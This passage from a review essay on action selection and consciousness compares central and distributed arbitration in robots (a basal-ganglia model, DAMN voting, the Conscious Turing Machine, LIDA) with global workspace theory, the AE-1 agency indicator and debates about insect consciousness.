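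The robot succeeded in all 30 trials with λ between 0.20 and 0.28, and failed in every trial at 0.12 or below and at 0.46. At low levels, the switch opened only partway, so the robot moved slowly or stopped, much as people with Parkinson's disease do when they lose dopamine. Sometimes it gripped a cylinder but ended the action before raising its arm. Its sensors then registered the arm as an obstacle, and it circled slowly until the trial ended.

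High enough salience could compensate for low dopamine. At λ = 0.15 the robot reached its first cylinder after an average of 67 seconds in successful trials and 52 seconds in failed ones. The extra time had made it hungrier, which raised the salience of picking the cylinder up. Prescott and colleagues compare this with patients who have trouble walking but move almost normally when escaping from a fire.

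At high levels, the losing behaviours still influenced the robot's movement. While the robot followed a wall, a faint command to seek cylinders could push it off course. It then lost track of the wall, the salience of wall-following collapsed, and cylinder-seeking took over. To measure this effect, Prescott and colleagues ran another 90 trials in which they set every losing behaviour's output to zero. With λ above 0.3, the robot kept to its first activity for an average of 45 seconds before it began to forage, compared with 32 seconds when the losing behaviours could still influence movement. Part of the competition had therefore taken place outside the switch, because the movements one behaviour produced changed what another could sense.

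The simulated circuit did not select cleanly between two strong, evenly matched bids at any level of dopamine. This is a weakness of the model rather than of central arbitration, since a simple rule could pick a winner every time. The circuit also favours whichever behaviour is already in control. At some levels of λ, a challenger needed 176 per cent of the current winner's salience to replace it.

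### Voting on the next move

A central arbiter can combine the preferences of several behaviours instead of handing control to one. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes an arbiter for robot vehicles in which behaviours such as road following and obstacle avoidance vote for or against each possible action. The arbiter weights each behaviour's votes by its priority, adds them up, and chooses the action with the highest total.

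Suppose the example robot's charger is still to the left and an obstacle is still straight ahead, but the sample is now beyond the obstacle. With equal weights, the votes might be as follows.

| | Hard left | Soft left | Straight | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Collecting | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Avoidance | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
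| Total | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The robot's behaviours vote on which way to turn, and it turns softly to the left, although none of them ranked that option first. A switch that let only the recharging behaviour act would have turned the robot hard left, and one that let only the collecting behaviour act would have driven it towards the obstacle. Averaging the behaviours' preferred turns could also steer it towards the obstacle, whereas voting lets the avoidance behaviour count against that direction.

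Compromise works better for choosing a steering angle than for choosing between recharging and collecting. The arbiter also needs every behaviour to assess every option, which may be more than a good decision requires. Bryson's *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* compares an extended version of Rosenblatt and Payton's earlier voting design with an architecture that attends to only part of its surroundings. The voting design had been the best performer in a demanding simulated world, but Bryson found that an agent could still do very well if it ignored much of that world while pursuing important goals.

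### What reaches the losing behaviours

In the example robot, a switch of this kind would receive only the saliences of recharging and collecting. When it unblocks recharging, the command to turn left goes straight to the wheels, and the collecting behaviour, the map and the report module do not receive the charger's position.

A losing behaviour in the Sheffield model does receive some information. In the 2006 trials, the average signal blocking the losers rose to 182 per cent of its resting level when another behaviour won cleanly. In principle, that rise could indicate to a loser that a rival had won, but not which one, because the circuit adds up activity from all the behaviours without labelling its source. If two rivals swapped saliences, the signal to a third behaviour would settle at the same value.

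The winning behaviour receives feedback through the thalamus, which strengthens its bid and, for picking up or depositing a cylinder, starts the clock that times the movements. This feedback lets the behaviour proceed but gives it no new sensory information. Dopamine reaches every channel in the model, but only as a single scalar signal. The model therefore arbitrates centrally without broadcasting content.

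Rosenblatt's arbiter receives more detailed bids. A vote of 1.0 for a hard left turn gives it some information about direction but none about the charger. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation* also describes a version in which behaviours rate possible states of the world instead of actions. The arbiter combines the ratings in a local map and uses it to evaluate possible actions. This brings together information from many sources, but if only the arbiter reads the map, a behaviour that needs the charger's position still has to get it some other way. Letting every behaviour read the map would add broadcast without changing how the robot counts votes.

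Selection and broadcast may be harder to separate in the brain. Large areas of cortex with mainly cognitive roles send signals to the basal ganglia, and many of these pathways loop back through the thalamus to where they began. Redgrave and colleagues therefore suggested that the same kind of circuit might settle competition for attention or for working memory, the limited store of information kept available for a current task. If a switch let "charger to the left" into a memory that every process could read, the memory would broadcast the message, and the switch would control what was broadcast while still handling only salience.

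Redgrave and colleagues based this suggestion largely on anatomy and offered it as a possibility. They also cautioned that a striatal neuron's response to a cognitive variable does not show that the basal ganglia take part in cognition beyond settling access to it, because such variables can affect the salience of any bid. A gate on memory could also be separate from the gate on movement, since the basal ganglia contain partly separate regions for motor, cognitive and motivational signals. If the basal ganglia contain both gates, damage to them could change both what the brain broadcasts and what the animal does, and an experimenter who saw only the altered behaviour could not tell which gate had failed.

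## How does a global workspace select, broadcast and lead to action?

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in the 1980s. In his account, the contents of many parallel processes compete to enter a workspace with limited capacity before any of them is broadcast.

### A blackboard for specialists

Baars borrowed the design from computer science. In the 1970s Raj Reddy and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a program that recognised speech. Its modules specialised in sounds, syllables, words or grammar, and communicated through a shared data structure called the blackboard. One module might post a likely syllable, and another would read that syllable and post a word containing it.

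A scheduler separate from the blackboard rated the waiting modules and ran the most promising one. The program that inspired the theory therefore already had one part for making content available and another for allocating computing time among competing modules.

To show that the mind has a similar design, *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (Baars, 1988) compares conscious processes with closely matched unconscious ones. People see an ambiguous drawing of a cube in only one way at a time, and can count only about four to six unrelated objects at a glance. Unconscious processes have much greater capacity and can hold both meanings of an ambiguous word at once.

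Unconscious processes are also efficient at routine tasks but poor at handling changes. A driver who means to stop for groceries may arrive home without them because the goal was not conscious at the turn for the shop. The driver followed the usual route out of habit, and the two options never competed in the workspace.

Baars thought consciousness required more than broadcast. In the preface to a 2011 edition of his book, he wrote that the theory may include five necessary conditions and many discussions cover only one of them. He also argues in the book that conscious contents are internally consistent and informative, meaning that they require the system to adapt in some way.

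### Ignition in the brain

From the late 1990s, Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues developed a neuronal version of the theory. Their workspace is a network of neurons whose long fibres connect the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate regions of the cortex with one another and with more specialised areas. When one pattern of activity takes over the network, it inhibits competing patterns, and the long fibres carry its content across the brain.

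They call the takeover ignition. It is sudden because the neurons excite one another once their activity is high enough. A toy equation shows the effect:

dx/dt = −x + stimulus + feedback

Here *x* is the activity of the network, and feedback is 1 when *x* is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This feedback can turn a small difference in the stimulus into a large and lasting difference in activity. A stimulus of 0.45 raises the activity to 0.45 and holds it there until the stimulus ends. A stimulus of 0.55 raises the activity past 0.5, which switches on the feedback, and the activity climbs to 1.55. When this stimulus ends, the activity falls only to 1 and stays there until something inhibits it.

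The stimulus of 0.55 must also last about 2.4 units of time to push the activity past the threshold. A shorter one fades without causing ignition.

Brain imaging broadly fits this picture. Dehaene and colleagues flashed words at 15 people and hid some by showing other images immediately before or after them. Visible words produced about twelve times as much activity as hidden ones in a region of the left visual cortex, and they also activated parietal and frontal areas. However, people could report only the visible words, so some of the wider activity may reflect preparing a report rather than seeing the word.

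The Cogitate Consortium published a stricter test in 2025. Supporters of the neuronal workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, had agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at clearly visible faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The workspace theory predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and again when it vanished, because the content of consciousness changes both times.

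The researchers generally found no ignition when the image vanished. The prefrontal cortex carried information about the category of an image, such as whether it was a face, but little about some other features people could see, such as which way the face was turned. A defender of the theory could reply that people had stopped attending to the image before it disappeared, so its disappearance never entered the workspace. But this reply makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can measure attention independently. The results also challenge the rival theory. They don't show how a workspace would choose an action, because nobody in the experiment had to choose between competing goals.

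### From a conscious goal to a movement

After "charger to the left" is broadcast, something must still turn the wheels. Baars explained how conscious contents lead to action by reviving the nineteenth-century psychologist William James's ideomotor theory. James described lying in bed on a freezing morning, unable to make himself get up. He thought that people usually get up without winning any inner struggle. For a moment they stop thinking about the warmth and the cold, the idea of getting up occurs to them without opposition, and they find themselves on their feet.

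On this account an action has up to four conscious components: an image of the result, perhaps an image of a competing goal, a "go" signal, and sensory feedback from the movement. Everything else is automatic. In Baars's workspace version, the image of the goal goes out to many unconscious processes, and those that can help achieve it start doing so. Other processes check the goal against their own criteria, and any that detects a problem can compete to put an objection or a different goal into the workspace. If the goal stays conscious long enough, the action follows.

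In the robot, the goal "at the charger" would enter the workspace, and the steering would start to respond. The collecting process might then push "sample in the gripper" into the workspace before the robot had moved far. Neither goal would control the wheels until it had stayed in the workspace long enough. No component adds up the objections or chooses between the goals. Many processes can block an action, and it goes ahead if none of them does so in that time.

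Baars therefore calls voluntary action "tacitly edited action". A slip of the tongue is an action that the unconscious editors would have corrected with enough time and capacity. His example is the Reverend Spooner, who is supposed to have told a student "you have deliberately tasted two worms" when he meant "wasted two terms". If Spooner had repeated the slip on purpose, the sounds would have been the same, but the action would have been voluntary.

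Baars also cites an experiment by Langer and Imber on the effects of losing conscious access to the details of a task. Participants learned to translate letters into a simple code. After coding two sentences they could still describe the steps, but after six the task had become automatic. Some participants then did a different task in which they were called "Assistants", a title meant to lower their confidence, before returning to the code. Assistants for whom the code had become automatic made four times as many errors as before and took 40 per cent longer. Assistants with less practice did as well as people who had been called "Bosses".

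Langer and Imber's result fits the idea that people need conscious access to check their own performance. It supports the ideomotor account less strongly, because the participants had only one goal and the experiment did not measure whether any content was broadcast.

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider, 2017) argues differently for the link with action. It separates two kinds of conscious processing. C1 is the global availability of information, as in a workspace, and C2 is self-monitoring, such as knowing how confident one is. A system could have either without the other.

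Their argument for C1 starts with a thirsty elephant that walks many kilometres to a water hole. The elephant has to combine what it sees and smells with what it remembers, choose a destination, stick to the choice, and coordinate its behaviour until it arrives. Simple organisms can manage with unconscious competition between sensorimotor systems. That solution fails, they argue, when an animal has to bridge long delays and resist short-term temptations.

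They contrast the elephant with a car whose low-fuel light comes on while the car drives past petrol stations marked on its navigation map. Information about fuel reaches the dashboard but not the navigation system. If the two shared information, the car could plan a stop.

The elephant needs several things that an engineer could supply separately. Rosenblatt's driving arbiter could pool information without broadcasting it, and a bonus for the current winner can make a system stick to its choice. Broadcast is most useful after the elephant has chosen, when information about where it is going must reach its memory, senses and legs. The argument therefore gives a good reason to combine these functions in one architecture, but it does not prove that they depend on a single mechanism.

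### Contests in pairs

The Conscious Turing Machine specifies every step of the competition for the workspace. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, define it as a machine with 2²⁴ (about 17 million) processors and a stage that holds one item, called a chunk, at a time. Each chunk contains a short message, the address of the processor that sent it, the time, and a positive or negative value. The size of the value indicates how important the message is, and the sign indicates whether it is good or bad news.

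At every clock tick, each processor enters a chunk at the bottom of a branching tree. Chunks from neighbouring processors compete in pairs, and one from each pair moves up to the next round. After 24 rounds, a single chunk reaches the stage, and every processor receives it one tick later.

A weighted coin toss settles each contest. Every chunk has a weight *f*, which in the simplest version is the size of its value. Suppose four chunks, A to D, have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and A meets B while C meets D. A beats B with a probability of 4/7, and the winner carries their combined weight of 7 into the next round.

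| Chunk | Weight | Chance in first round | Chance in final, if it gets there | Chance of reaching the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4/7 | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| B | 3 | 3/7 | 7/10 | 3/10 |
| C | 2 | 2/3 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 | 3/10 | 1/10 |

Each chunk's overall chance equals its own weight divided by the total. The same cancellation works in a tree of any size. Let S₁ be the combined weight of the two chunks in the first contest, S₂ the combined weight of the four below the second, and so on up to S, the combined weight of all the chunks. The chance that chunk *i* wins every round is

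(fᵢ / S₁) × (S₁ / S₂) × (S₂ / S₃) × … × (last subtotal / S) = fᵢ / S

because each subtotal appears once above the line and once below it. It follows that the order of the processors along the bottom of the tree makes no difference. If winners carried only their own weight forward, A's chance would be 41 per cent in this arrangement and 49 per cent if it met D first.

Random choice matters as well, because without it the winner can depend on the order of the chunks. *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2020) also describes a version in which the heavier chunk always wins. With weights of 3, 3, 1 and 4 in that order, the first chunk wins because it enters the final with a combined weight of 6 against 5. If the second and third chunks swap places, the chunk with a weight of 4 wins instead.

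Each contest in the tree involves at most two chunks, and there is no central executive, but every chunk must pass through the same tree to reach the stage. Like the proposed switch in the basal ganglia, the tree looks central from the outside even though its internal workings look distributed.

All these contests happen before the winning content is conscious. Blum and Blum define conscious attention as the moment when all the processors receive the broadcast, so a chunk that loses in the tree never becomes conscious. At ten ticks a second, the 24 rounds take 2.4 seconds. They suggest that contests among eight chunks at a time, which would cut the total to 0.8 seconds, are closer to what happens in a brain.

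### Choosing a content and choosing an action

Random contests work well for choosing what reaches the stage, but they would work badly for steering a robot. Blum and Blum chose them partly so that two chunks of nearly equal weight would each spend about half the time on the stage. If "recharge" has a weight of 0.62 and "collect" has 0.60, and nothing else competes, their chances are about 51 and 49 per cent. A mind can usefully alternate between two thoughts, but a robot that chose its direction this way would change course at about half of all ticks.

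However, the content on the stage can itself be a proposed action. In one of Blum and Blum's examples, a fuel gauge submits an urgent negative chunk, which wins the competition and reaches every processor. Different processors then suggest responses, which compete in the same tree, and an actuator carries out the winner.

Blum and Blum list seven parts of the machine, and none of them is a separate contest for control of the motors. Commands come from the processors rather than the stage. The machine also forms direct links between processors whose chunks have followed one another on the stage, and these links let it act without a broadcast. Learning to ride a bicycle takes many broadcasts, but a practised machine can ride using its links and swerve away from a car before any chunk could climb the tree to the stage. It can keep working with the broadcast switched off, and Blum and Blum then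 call it an "unconscious zombie". If a link triggers one command to an actuator while a broadcast triggers another, something else has to settle the conflict.

The most important chunk can also lose the contest. In a more general version, a chunk's weight is the size of its value plus *d* times the value itself, where *d* is a fixed "disposition" between −1 and 1. If low fuel has a value of −4 and a nearby sample has +3, low fuel wins 57 per cent of the time when *d* is zero. When *d* is 0.5, the weights become 2 and 4.5, and low fuel wins only 31 per cent of the time. When *d* is 1, low fuel never wins, so the machine keeps attending to the sample even as its fuel runs out.

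The model shows that a workspace can select its contents through local contests, but it provides no independent evidence that broadcasting makes a system conscious. Blum and Blum take it as an axiom that a broadcast to all processors produces a unified experience. Their claim that machines will inevitably be conscious depends on this axiom and others, so anyone who doubts that broadcast is enough for consciousness can accept the mathematics without accepting the conclusion.

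### Broadcast first, behaviour second

The computer scientist Stan Franklin and his colleagues built a workspace program called IDA, which found new postings for sailors in the US Navy and negotiated with them by email. Baars and Franklin (2003) used it to analyse how people rehearse words and use visual images in working memory. Its successor, LIDA, can also learn.

LIDA works in a repeating cycle. It first builds a model of its current situation from sensory input and memory. Small programs that detect particular kinds of information then form coalitions around parts of this model. These coalitions compete for the workspace, and LIDA broadcasts the content of the strongest one throughout the system.

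The system chooses a behaviour after the broadcast. The broadcast content reaches a store of known procedures and activates those that suit the situation. If LIDA controlled the example robot, a broadcast of "battery low, charger to the left" might activate one procedure for driving to the charger and another for saving power by standing still. A separate action-selection stage would then choose between them. Even if information about the sample had lost the earlier competition for broadcast, collecting the sample could still compete at this stage.

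Franklin based this second stage on a network designed by Pattie Maes, who also worked with Brooks on the robot that learned to walk. Behaviours in her network pass activation to others that would help them and inhibit those that would interfere with them. The system then runs the most active behaviour that is possible in the current situation and has passed a threshold. Much of the competition happens through direct links between behaviours, but the final step compares them all.

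For some decisions, IDA also used a version of the ideomotor account. One small program proposed a posting for a sailor by bringing it into the workspace, and another started a timer. If no other program raised an objection or a rival proposal in time, IDA adopted the posting. An objection reset the timer. Since two proposals could interrupt each other forever, Franklin weakened a proposal each time it returned, and the time limit could also be shortened after each restart. James's account doesn't guarantee that such a conflict will end, because he relies on the competing thoughts to lapse by themselves.

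### Rehearsing an action before releasing it

In 2006 the roboticist Murray Shanahan described a model that puts a workspace alongside a selector modelled on the basal ganglia, and tested it on a simulated wheeled robot with a camera. The model has two loops. In the outer loop, what the robot sees suggests an action, and the resulting movement changes what it sees. In the inner loop, the suggested action goes to areas that predict what the robot would see next, and that prediction can suggest another action. The robot can therefore rehearse a series of moves without making them.

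The workspace is part of the inner loop. Several areas modelled on the association cortex compete to supply the next predicted scene, and the winner broadcasts its prediction to the rest. Another component, modelled on the amygdala, rates the predicted scene as good or bad and raises or lowers the salience of the action under consideration. The selector blocks the action until its salience is high enough.

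Suppose the robot first considers turning right towards the sample. The inner loop predicts that the robot will run out of power on the way back, and the salience of turning right falls. The robot then considers turning left. The loop predicts that it will reach the charger, and the selector allows the movement. The broadcast carries the imagined scenes, while the selector receives only a measure of how strongly to favour each action.

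Shanahan's arrangement addresses a weakness in the Sheffield model built by Prescott and colleagues, where a behaviour's salience depended on the current situation but not on what the behaviour would lead to. In Shanahan's design, a currently attractive goal can lose because the robot predicts a problem, even one it has never experienced. The robot's world was very simple, so the experiment showed that the design could work, but not that it could handle many competing goals.

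### What the cycle gains in real time

Shanahan's robot has to go through selection and broadcast several times before it acts. Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* that this repetition is useful in itself, and they identify three benefits for a robot in a changing environment.

The first benefit is a flexible order of work. In a fixed pipeline, object detection might always pass its results to route planning, whereas in a workspace any module can respond to any broadcast. A robot that keeps bumping into people can therefore call on a person-detection module halfway through planning a route. The second benefit is memory. A module that records successive broadcasts can recall how an earlier problem unfolded, so a result that previously took three cycles to reach might be available by the second.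 LIDA already stores its broadcasts this way.

The third benefit is fast interruption. If a robot senses an object slipping from its grip, that information can enter the workspace immediately and reach the modules for movement, vision and planning together. But direct connections can be faster. Brooks's robot Allen used a dedicated wire to stop for a person, and Blum and Blum's machine uses direct links for anything too urgent to wait for the stage. Broadcast helps more after the emergency stop, when several modules need information about what went wrong before the robot can try something else.

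Nakanishi and colleagues ran no simulations or robot trials, and they acknowledge that the benefits remain theoretical. They also note that these benefits depend on how well the system selects what to broadcast, and that nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably in a changing environment. Making content available may be easier than selecting it. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) found that concepts became readable early in the training of vision-language models, while reliable selection of the concepts a question called for developed later.

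## Why would weighing competing goals count as evidence of consciousness?

One of the fourteen indicators that Butlin and colleagues list, AE-1, directly concerns the choice between goals. It is the first of two indicators for agency and embodiment. A system has it if it learns from feedback and chooses outputs that serve its goals, "especially where this involves flexible responsiveness to competing goals". The definition does not mention a centre, but part of the argument for it does.

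### The reasoning behind AE-1

A standard AI textbook counts anything that senses its environment and acts on it as an agent, which includes thermostats and every AI system. Butlin and colleagues also require that an agent's outputs affect its later inputs, that it pursue goals, and that it learn which outputs serve them. The learning requirement excludes thermostats. An image classifier does not qualify either, because the label it gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

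The emphasis on learning comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. He argued that an output is an action only if the system produces it because of the system's own sensitivity to the output's benefits. A thermostat switches on the heating because an engineer designed it to, and a plant turns towards the light because its ancestors evolved to, so neither is acting by Dretske's standard. A rat is acting when it presses a lever because pressing has brought food before.

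AE-1 also describes only what happens inside the system. Suppose a robot's wheels never turn, but by coincidence its camera images change exactly as if they had. This robot could perform the same computations as one that moves, and a computational functionalist has to treat the two alike. The indicator therefore does not require the system to affect a real environment.

The words about competing goals have a different source. An animal's goals can change because it learns to value something new, as when a dog comes to value a sound that precedes food, or because its needs change, as when a rat that has just eaten ignores food and looks for water. Butlin and colleagues find the link with consciousness stronger when needs change, for two reasons. Responding to changing needs "may require a centralised architecture", in which information about value from several sources comes together. The animal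 must also compare states as different as thirst and fear, and it might do so by their valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant they feel.

The physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed in 1992 that pleasure is the common currency of motivation, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers has since defended a related view. Someone deciding whether to leave a warm house to buy food has to compare cold with hunger, and no physical unit measures both. On Cabanac's account, the person compares how good or bad each option feels.

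If Cabanac is right, an animal that compares its needs probably has feelings. But the common scale used to compare needs may not be felt. The Sheffield foraging robot compares hunger with fear by adding up weighted numbers, and its designers didn't need to assume that it felt either. People can report that their choices follow their feelings, which supports Cabanac's account of people. For an animal or a machine, evidence of a common scale is evidence of feeling only if there is some other reason to think the scale is felt.

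Butlin and colleagues say only that flexible goals may need a centre and that felt valence could be the common scale for comparing them. They also report that some philosophers think a being unable to act at all could still be conscious, in which case agency would not be necessary for consciousness either.

### A conscious program in a few lines?

The later journal version of their work, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), treats agency as a possible background condition. Fire needs oxygen, for example, but a room full of air is not evidence of a fire. If agency plays a similar role in consciousness, its absence would count heavily against consciousness, while its presence would count only slightly in favour.

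The journal version also describes a "minimal implementation problem", in which very simple systems can satisfy a loosely worded condition. AE-1 is vulnerable to this problem. For example, a program might have two needs, hunger at 0.8 and fatigue at 0.6, and estimates of how much relief it gets from eating and from resting, both starting at 0.5. The program multiplies each need by its estimate and acts on the larger product, so it eats (0.40 against 0.30). It then moves the estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the relief it actually got.

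If the food is worthless and the needs stay the same, the product for eating falls to 0.36, then 0.324, then 0.292. After three failures, the program rests instead. It has learned from feedback and responded to competing goals, yet hardly anyone would think it conscious. An investigator could demand more needs or more varied learning, but it is hard to know what to demand without an account of why weighing goals should count as evidence. The fullest accounts come from research on animals.

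### A centre in the midbrain

When an animal turns its head, everything it sees shifts, and it has to tell this shift apart from real movement in the world. A single model that combines sight, hearing and touch can correct for the animal's own movement once, instead of separately for each sense. It can also do so more accurately, because each sense supplies different information about how the body is moving.

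The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker built a theory of consciousness on the weighing of competing goals. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) places the centre of this process in the upper brainstem, which is far older than the cortex. Its superior colliculus maps where things are in relation to the body. The hypothalamus registers needs such as hunger. The basal ganglia and neighbouring structures combine this information with past experience to select a target and an action. Merker holds that the resulting model of the animal in its surroundings, weighted by its current needs, is enough for experience.

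Such a model relates the food's location to the animal's hunger, so it contains much more than the bids that Redgrave and colleagues' central switch compares.

Part of his evidence is that children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex, still respond to some of what happens around them. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, add that cortical damage can change what people experience, but no single part of the cortex seems necessary for them to experience anything. Damage to the midbrain is much more likely to remove consciousness altogether.

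Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021) dispute this evidence in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*. They point out that removing the superior colliculus has only modest effects on vision in rodents and primates, while damage to the primary visual cortex makes people blind. Children with hydranencephaly often keep some cortex, and a young cortex can reorganise after an injury. Klein and Barron answer that the cortex shapes the contents of human experience while the midbrain supplies the capacity for it. That answer makes the theory consistent with the lesions but harder to test, because the loss of a particular experience no longer counts against it.

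The midbrain may also be less unified than the theory suggests. In rats, the part of the superior colliculus that represents the upper visual field, where predators tend to appear, triggers escape. The part that represents the lower field, where food is more likely, triggers approach. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that these two parts send signals to the basal ganglia along largely separate routes.

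Most researchers who study human consciousness think the upper brainstem's role is to keep the cortex working. A review of animal emotion, *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, calls Merker's position "a distinctly minority view" but adds that current evidence does not rule it out.

### Insects, jellyfish and worms

Merker originally excluded insects, relying on a 1989 account of the insect nervous system in which the brain collects sensory information while clusters of neurons further down the body choose the movements. According to Klein and Barron, Brooks's paper on his walking robot Genghis inspired that account.

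They consider the account outdated. Small injuries near a structure called the central complex can leave an insect unable to start moving on its own. In *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*, Fiore, Dolan and colleagues (2015) describe a cockroach whose brain is disconnected from its nerve cord. It still walks forward when something touches its abdomen, but it cannot change direction in response to anything new. Its stepping is controlled locally, much as in Genghis, but its steering depends on the brain.

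Klein and Barron argue that the insect brain does the job Merker assigns to the vertebrate midbrain. The central complex combines sight, touch and information about the insect's own movement to locate it in space. The mushroom bodies, a pair of structures involved in learning, store the value of past encounters, and small groups of neurons adjust the insect's responses according to hunger and other needs. They conclude that if this kind of processing is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should be enough in insects. Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, describes this as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory, so it can be no stronger than Merker's theory. Merker broadly accepted the extension to insects.

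Fiore and colleagues instead liken the central complex to the basal ganglia and suggest that both may descend from a circuit for selecting actions in an ancestor that lived more than 540 million years ago. On their account, the central complex arbitrates between competing actions as well as mapping space.

Klein and Barron argue that two simpler animals are not conscious. A box jellyfish hunts with eyes that have lenses, but each sense organ steers the animal by acting on nearby muscle, and nothing brings the information together, so they conclude that it has no experience. Søvik and Perry (2016) likewise hold that sentience requires a centralised nervous system. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has one and can learn, but it cannot sense where things are. A starving worm moves about more, in random directions, whereas a hungry ant or bee heads for a place where it has found food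 before. For Klein and Barron, then, centralisation is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.

Critics have raised several objections to the insect argument. The most relevant here concerns the inference from what an animal does to how its brain is organised. Cruse and Schilling, who work on insect walking and robotics, doubt that insects need an integrated model of space. *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (Cruse and Schilling, 2016) extends Klein and Barron's comparison to robots. If separate processes can guide an insect home, its navigation is not evidence of a unified model.

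Key and colleagues argue instead that experience depends on the brain's awareness of its own sensory processing, which requires circuits that predict that processing. They find no such circuits for harmful stimuli in the fruit fly and conclude that flies cannot feel pain, though they say their model may be incomplete. Key made a similar argument in 2016, and Klein and Barron (2016) replied in *Insect consciousness* that it was unclear what awareness of processing meant. If it requires only summaries of sensory data or feedback loops, insects have it.

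Other commentators asked why a bee could not do everything Klein and Barron describe without feeling anything. Klein and Barron expect this worry to disappear as science advances, but that is more a philosophical commitment than an answer. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a survey of the behavioural and neural evidence, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) concede that there can be no formal certainty about insect consciousness, partly because scientists do not agree on what produces consciousness even in humans.

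### Learning and trade-offs as markers

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that an ability they call unlimited associative learning marks the point in evolution at which a lineage became conscious. An animal with this ability can learn about new stimuli and combinations of stimuli, connect events separated in time, build one association on another, and quickly change the value it gives to something. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal could not do all this without a set of capacities that are together sufficient for consciousness. These include a flexible system of values that can weigh different needs, and access across the brain to what the animal perceives, remembers and values.

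*The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* goes further, predicting that the arthropods and cephalopods capable of such learning have something like a workspace. This prediction still has to be tested, so it cannot yet support the claim that such learning requires a workspace.

Butlin and colleagues decided against making unlimited associative learning an indicator for AI, because an artificial system might learn this way through an architecture quite unlike an animal's and lack some of the capacities that made the learning significant. The same objection applies to the part of AE-1 about competing goals. If weighing goals matters because of the centralised architecture behind it, a machine that weighs them by some other means satisfies the indicator without having the property that justified it.

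Tests of animal sentience rely on a similar inference from behaviour to architecture. *Invertebrate sentience welfare and policy* (Crump, 2023) describes sentience as the capacity for feelings such as pain, pleasure and fear. Crump and others, led by Jonathan Birch, wrote a 2021 report to the British government that set out eight criteria for sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives. One criterion is the motivational trade-off, in which an animal weighs harm against reward, for example by accepting a mild shock for rich food but not for poor food.

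The criterion requires enough flexibility to indicate central, integrative processing with a common measure of value. This implies that a trade-off alone might not involve a centre, but the criterion does not specify how much flexibility is enough.

### Can an animal weigh its goals without a centre?

A system can weigh competing goals without a central arbiter, through behaviours that inhibit one another. This can produce the same trade-off as a central arbiter would, so an observer who sees only the trade-off cannot tell which design produced it.

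In *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), Klein and Barron note that the nematode gives less weight to food once it is full, and that its drives inhibit one another in parallel. They still deny that it is likely to be conscious, so by their own account weighing needs is not enough to show that an animal is conscious.

This account requires a "phenomenal interface", a process that puts perception, bodily needs and remembered values into a common framework. A foraging bee, for example, has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy and avoid predators, and it benefits from its efforts only when it returns to the hive. For each possible action, the interface estimates a separate value for each need. On this account, the brain should not simply add these values up, and weighing drives in parallel amounts to doing so.

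Adding up can miss something, as this example shows. A robot can make only one stop before a long drive, and the drive requires at least 3 units of power and 3 of coolant.

| Stop | Power | Coolant | Weighted sum, with weights *w* and 1 − *w* | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10*w* | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *w*) | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only C will get the robot through the drive. But a robot that adds up weighted values never chooses C, because either A or B scores at least 5 whatever value between 0 and 1 the designer gives *w*. A robot that judges each option by the smaller of its two amounts always chooses C.

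That rule works only if, for each stop, some component has both numbers, but the component need not be central. The behaviour for visiting C could compare its own two numbers and bid 4, the behaviours for A and B would each bid 0, and mutual inhibition would then select C. Parallel competition is limited to weighted sums only if the competing behaviours compute nothing more complicated before they bid.

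The better argument for a centre is practical. If each behaviour has its own system of values, every need has to connect to every behaviour. With 20 needs and 100 behaviours, that takes 2,000 links. A shared system takes one link from each need and one to each behaviour, or 120. Separate systems also make learning harder, because if stop C closes, the change has to be learned separately for each behaviour that relied on it, whereas a shared system needs only one entry changed. Without a shared system, an animal that keeps finding new things to value would have to keep extending every behaviour. Klein and Barron make a related point about evolution, that a shared interface lets a species gain a new sense organ or pair of limbs without having to solve the whole problem of choice again.

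Open-ended revaluation across many needs is reasonable evidence of integration in an animal, because nervous tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain and evolution has to modify what already exists. It is weaker evidence in a machine, because an engineer can easily add thousands of links or train separate components on the same data.

Even in an animal, weighing competing goals is evidence for central *valuation*, which is different from central arbitration. Klein and Barron place the choice of action after the interface, "downstream of phenomenal consciousness". They leave open how the animal makes that choice, and suggest it might use a rule as simple as carrying on unless there is a compelling reason to switch. An animal could therefore meet their theory's requirements for consciousness and still make the final choice through local competition.

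### How simple robots fare

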